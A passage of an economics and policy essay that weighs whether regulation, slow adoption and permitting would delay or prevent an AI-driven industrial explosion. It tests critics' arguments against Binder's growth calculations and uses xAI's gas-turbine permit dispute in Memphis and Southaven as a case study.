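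Unlike those examples, the essay's main historical case comes from factories. For nearly forty years after Edison opened his first central power station, electricity did little for productivity. Factory owners gained much from it only when they redesigned their buildings around production lines, reorganised the work and changed how they hired and trained people.

This is good evidence that existing factories adapt slowly, but an industrial explosion would consist mostly of new ones. After the stock of factories had doubled three times, at least seven-eighths of it would be new, and builders could design the new factories for robots from the start. Someone would still have to find the right layout, which took American industry decades of trial and error. AI could run many such trials at once, though each would need a real building.

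A separate part of the argument is that AI needs trials in the real world. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a conversation in the magazine Asterisk, Cotra and Narayanan discuss two reasons why these trials slow AI down. Developers have to wait for the data, and people may not want to be test subjects. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop partly for these reasons. The second reason mostly disappears in a factory without people, because a clumsy robot there can damage little except other machines.

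Binder answers arguments of this kind in his AI Frontiers essay. He expects AI workers to enter the economy more as skilled labourers do than as cars or trains did, and he notes that people took up generative AI faster than the personal computer or the internet. Narayanan and Kapoor dispute the comparison of adoption speeds. In a survey from August 2024, 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but only 0.5 to 3.5% of working hours involved it. The survey is more than two years old and use has grown since, but their distinction between trying a tool and depending on it still holds.

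Binder's remark that a few years of slow adoption are "a rounding error" assumes the delay will be short, but Narayanan and Kapoor argue that it will last decades. The forty years that electricity needed are twice the gap between 2030 and 2050, the two dates Binder mentions for the arrival of human-level AI. Still, however long slow adoption lasts, it affects when an industrial explosion would start, not how fast it would run.

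Narayanan and Kapoor went further in September 2025, in a guide to the essay in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. They expect gradual effects even if AI learns to improve its own design, because the obstacles lie outside the technology. Their example is air traffic control, which still uses mid-twentieth-century equipment although everyone can see the harm in the delay. Air traffic control has no competitors, and neither do planning offices or courts, but steelmakers do. The example therefore fits the agencies that approve factories much better than the firms that build them. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI does learn to improve itself.

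*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Narayanan and Kapoor's 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, attributes Washington's difficulty with ordinary policymaking to decades of accumulating veto points and procedure. A Congress weakened in this way would struggle to ban robots or to create the zones that some forecasters imagine. Narayanan and Kapoor add that this weakness tempts presidents to act alone, through emergency declarations or the Defense Production Act, which the president in *AI 2027* also uses. Paralysis could therefore lead to a long wait or a sudden exemption. They oppose emergency restrictions on AI and are neither predicting nor recommending a ban.

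In 2026, Kevin Bryan, an economist at the University of Toronto, restated the case for slow adoption on Benzell and Fradkin's podcast, Justified Posteriors. He accepts the technical forecasts of researchers inside the AI companies and disagrees only about what follows from them. He says individuals quickly adopt a technology for tasks they already do, while organisations are slower. Adoption takes longest when suppliers and regulators also have to change, as they did for shipping containers. A robot factory that bought its parts from other robot factories would need all of them to change.

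Bryan overstates his most striking example, the COVID vaccine, when he says it existed in January 2020 and waited only for government. Researchers had a design that January, but they still had to test it on tens of thousands of volunteers and manufacture the doses. Regulators authorised the first vaccines in December. The fastest previous vaccine, for mumps, took about four years, so the episode also shows how much agencies can speed up their procedures in an emergency.

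He is more measured about driverless cars. He expects all of the world's 500 largest cities to regulate them differently from human drivers in 2035, and would not be surprised if ten or more banned them. Even if nearly a hundred did, more than 400 would allow them. His forecast therefore implies extra cost and uneven delays, but leaves many places to build.

Bryan did not discuss Binder's tables, but he did comment on a survey in which forecasters imagine 2050 with cheap robots that can do nearly everything. He called a forecast of 1% growth in that world "a little crazy", because it is hard to write down a model with bottlenecks that strong. One explanation he offered was that governments might ban the robots. His case for slowness is therefore mainly about the years before such robots exist in large numbers, and it does little to challenge Binder's central calculation.

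### Mines, pipelines and planning law

The American economist Eli Dourado blames the rules more directly. Dourado, in *Heretical thoughts on AI* (2023), goes through four large sectors and argues that a shortage of intelligence is not what holds any of them back:

- In housing, the biggest cost in major cities comes from local land-use policy.
- In energy, anyone who wants to build a solar farm, a nuclear plant, a pipeline, a transmission line or a mine faces years of delay, public opposition and lawsuits.
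- In transport, the Biden administration opposed cutting even one person from the crews of freight trains, and supersonic flight over the United States was illegal when he wrote.
- In health, the cost of a clinical trial has risen from $10,000 to $500,000 per patient.

Computers and the internet did little to change any of this, and Dourado sees no reason to expect more from AI. Unless people do the slow political work of changing the rules, he expects weak productivity growth to continue "no matter how good AI models get".

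Binder replies to arguments about services that doctors, lawyers and babysitters are irrelevant to how fast an automated economy can grow. This also answers half of Dourado's list, because robots do not need homes or medicine. Housing and health could stagnate while industry doubled every year. The rail rule matters little, since one more crew member adds almost nothing to the cost of running a train that carries thousands of tons of ore.

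Dourado's energy passage is more relevant, because it covers industries that would supply much of what a growing robot economy needs besides machinery. Expensive mines would barely slow growth in Binder's model, but Dourado's complaint is about years of waiting, which the tables leave out.

Dourado's inference from the past is less secure. The internet made it easier to campaign for looser planning rules, but it did not make a delayed power plant much more costly to the country. Machines that could double a country's industry in a year would make such delays much more costly. Governments are already responding to AI companies' much smaller demand for power and sites, as South Korea's planned zones show. Dourado also admits that he has misjudged technology before. As a teenager in 1998, he watched a surfing video at one frame per second over a dial-up line and decided that online video would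 never work. He adds that he would have been right if he had said only that it would never contribute much to economic growth.

### Many small bottlenecks

In *The Great Inflection?* (2023), a debate in Asterisk, Matt Clancy and Besiroglu consider AI that can do most or all human work. Besiroglu is one of the two researchers behind Epoch's review of explosive growth. Clancy is an economist who studies innovation and worked at the time for Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving, Binder's employer). They define explosive growth as ten times the past century's rate, or roughly 20% a year, for at least a decade. Besiroglu put the chance of that at 65% and Clancy at 10 to 20%, with most of his probability at the slow end.

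Clancy expects "a billion little bottlenecks". He thinks some industries will lack materials or training data, and others will have to wait for crops to grow or rockets to blow up in tests. He expects rules to slow others, since builders need planning permission and environmental assessments, drug makers need clinical trials, self-flying aircraft need clearance, and many professions need licences. He doesn't think any single bottleneck would prevent explosive growth, but he thinks they probably would together. He expects legislators to update the rules eventually, at the speed of democratic politics.

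He adds that industries without bottlenecks would not keep overall growth high, because their products would become cheap and take up a smaller share of spending. An industry that doubles in a year adds about 20 percentage points to growth if it accounts for 20% of the economy, but only two if its share has fallen to 2%. GDP could then grow modestly while the number of robots doubled annually. Binder could accept all of this, because he forecasts physical output, not GDP.

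Another of Clancy's arguments is weaker against Binder. Clancy says firms have automated one task after another for a century while growth stayed near 2%, and he explains this with a model of invention. If machines take over 1% of research tasks each year, the freed workers can speed up the remaining tasks by 1%, but new ideas also become about 1% harder to find, so the two effects cancel. The economy Binder describes grows without new ideas, so harder research would not slow it.

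Clancy's list of licensed professions, however, includes engineers, architects and plumbers. In most American states, a licensed engineer has to seal the drawings for a large building. If that rule survived full automation, every new factory would need a person's signature, even if AI systems had checked the design.

Besiroglu's first reply is that a few tasks that resist automation cannot hold back the rest. He calculates that if AI did 75% of tasks, multiplying the digital workers tenfold might achieve as much as doubling all human work, and output could rise ten- or a hundredfold before growth slowed. This assumes that extra machine work can make up for missing human work. That is plausible for a task such as careful assembly, but extra drawings cannot replace a legally required seal. By Binder's arithmetic, a law that reserved a quarter of all tasks for people would allow output to grow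 only fourfold. Few laws today reserve close to a quarter of industrial tasks for people.

He also argues, as Epoch's review does, that the gains would tempt people to get round the rules, but concedes that regulation has held back nuclear energy and human genetic engineering. He also fears that AI could weaken democracy. Once human labour lost most of its value, the owners of AI could automate the suppression of protest, place data centres far from cities, and have the rules written to suit them.

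Clancy answers that these political arguments assume AI is already very powerful. If bottlenecks keep it from becoming so, nobody gains the money or influence to remove them. *AI 2027* avoids this objection only because its superintelligence arrives before it needs many new factories. Besiroglu ended with a range of 25 to 75%, saying that regulation involved too many unknowns to be confident either way.

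### Which claims the delay calculations support

| Critic | What law and institutions would do | Evidence from industries that robots need to expand |
|---|---|---|
| Narayanan and Kapoor | Delay the start, by decades | Electric motors in factories |
| Bryan | Delay the start, or prevent the explosion through a ban | Driverless vehicles |
| Dourado | Prevent it, unless politics changes | Mines, pipelines, power plants and transmission lines |
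| Clancy | Prevent it, in most cases | Planning permission, environmental assessment, licensed engineers |

None of the four critics mainly argues that law would slow an industrial explosion, although the calculations on added delay support that claim best. With a five-year wait on every new plant, and the materials already committed, the economy in Binder's calculation doubles in about three years instead of ten and a half months. Clancy comes closest to this view, since he gives explosive growth a small probability and puts most of that probability at the slow end of the explosive range.

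The calculations cannot be used to estimate how long firms would take to adopt robots, but they show that a late start is a milder problem than a wait on every plant. If one economy began at once but had a five-year wait on every plant, and another of equal size began ten years later with no waits, the late starter would catch up in about four and a half years.

Delay alone gives little support to the claim that law would prevent the explosion. To keep growth in Binder's model below Clancy and Besiroglu's figure of 20% a year, the average plant would have to be delayed about eight years after its owner had paid for it. American transmission lines take longer than that on average, but most factories don't need a new line.

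Dourado's argument is stronger if agencies lack the capacity to approve more projects, because that would limit growth as a quota does. His evidence that projects wait for years doesn't establish whether capacity is the problem. Testing this would require checking whether agencies approve more projects when more companies apply.

An outright ban could also prevent an industrial explosion. On 12 November 2026 Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, seeking to block further development of the most advanced AI models (Claims Journal, *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development*). The Oxford economist Carvalho suggests that a missing law could have the same effect as a ban, because AI may not set off a growth take-off without competition policy and changes to political institutions.

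Grilo objects that Binder shows an industrial explosion to be possible but says little about how likely it is, and this objection applies to all these disagreements. Estimating the probability would require combining the chance that AI learns to do physical work, the chance that a country with enough industry allows it, and the chance that nothing else prevents an industrial explosion. Binder gives no such figures. Besiroglu did combine probabilities, estimating an 80% chance that AI would match human abilities this century and a 65% chance that explosive growth would follow if it did, which gives 52% overall.

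Binder's tables are strong evidence against some of Clancy's bottlenecks, such as scarce minerals, and should raise anyone's estimate of how fast an unobstructed economy could grow. Grilo's remark limits what Binder has shown, but it doesn't support a rival forecast, because Grilo gives no probability of his own.

### xAI's turbines in Memphis and Southaven

A dispute in Memphis, Tennessee, is a real case to compare with these arguments. Elon Musk's company xAI builds data centres there to train its chatbot, Grok. Data centres differ from steelworks, but they also need land, a great deal of power and often an air permit, and xAI was in a hurry.

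xAI picked a disused appliance factory in March 2024 and, by its own count, built its first data centre, Colossus 1, in 122 days. The Southern Environmental Law Center's *Inside Memphis’ fight against xAI*, a timeline by lawyers for the project's opponents, gives the history of its power supply. Soon after the public announcement on 5 June 2024, the company began installing gas turbines. In August the county health department had no permits on file for the site, and xAI did not apply for one until January 2025, when it asked to run 15 turbines. Aerial photographs in April showed 35.

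In June 2025 the NAACP, a civil-rights organisation, gave notice that it would sue, and xAI then removed the unpermitted turbines. The county approved 15 turbines on 2 July, about a year after the first turbines arrived.

The second data centre, Colossus 2, followed the same pattern on a larger scale. The local chamber of commerce announced it in March 2025, and it was running by the end of that year, according to the Southern Environmental Law Center (2026). Its power comes from Southaven, across the state line in Mississippi, where an xAI affiliate bought the site of a former power station in July. The NAACP alleges in its complaint that xAI installed and started 27 turbines there between August and December without an air permit.

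On 9 January 2026 the US Environmental Protection Agency stated that even temporary turbines need permits. Five days later xAI applied to run 41 turbines at Southaven, Mississippi. The state approved the application on 10 March, 55 days later, although nobody had spoken in favour at a three-hour public hearing. Tesla, by contrast, waited more than two years for a permit for its factory at Grünheide.

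The NAACP sued xAI in April under the Clean Air Act, which lets private citizens enforce pollution law in court when regulators do not. In May it asked for an order to shut the turbines down while the case continued, and Earthjustice's *NAACP Asks Court for Emergency Action to Stop Illegal Air Pollution* alleged that xAI had added more in the meantime. The Justice Department tried to end the suit on constitutional grounds, but Judge Debra Brown rejected that attempt on 19 October, according to *xAI Citizen Suit Tests Clean Air Act Claims* (Jones, 2026).

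On 30 October she also refused xAI's own request to dismiss the case. Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit* (2026) quotes her finding that the turbines are not "mobile sources" under Mississippi's air-quality plan. She has not decided whether xAI broke the law. In late November, the latest case update in Earthjustice's *Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plants Shouldn’t Harm Our Communities* was the October ruling, and the updates showed no decision on the shutdown.

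So far the law has not stopped either data centre, and there is little sign that it has slowed them. Permits came about a year after the first turbines at one site and about seven months after at the other. The court took six and a half months to decide that the lawsuit could proceed. By then some of the Southaven turbines had been there for more than a year, long enough for the economy Binder describes to double.

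xAI's experience counts against the idea that energy projects always wait for years. The company mostly avoided the usual obstacles by using turbines it could set up quickly on land it already controlled. Clancy's bottlenecks are real, but a company with enough money can sometimes find a substitute for whatever is delayed.

Other parts of the case favour the critics. The lawsuit continued even though a county and a state had issued permits, the Justice Department had opposed the suit, and xAI had told an appeals court that the military relies on Grok for targeting. The power plant's location in a different state from the data centre did not help xAI either, because the Clean Air Act applies in both.

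A possible shutdown matters more than the penalty. Bloomberg Government's *NAACP Launches Clean Air Lawsuit Over xAI ‘Colossus’ Data Center* (2026) reports that the NAACP wants up to $124,400 for each day of violation, or about $45 million for a full year. In Binder's economy, $10 billion of plant would grow by about $22 million a day. At that rate, a company would earn back the year's fine in about two days, so it would have a strong incentive to build before the legal questions are settled. A shutdown would cost far more, because the company would already have paid for chips that it could no longer fully power.

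Few of the projects that an industrial explosion needs could copy xAI's approach. Copper mines and transmission lines can't be delivered on trailers, and a company needs permission before it can dig a mine or run a line across land that belongs to hundreds of other people. For those projects, the years of delay that Dourado describes come before construction can start.
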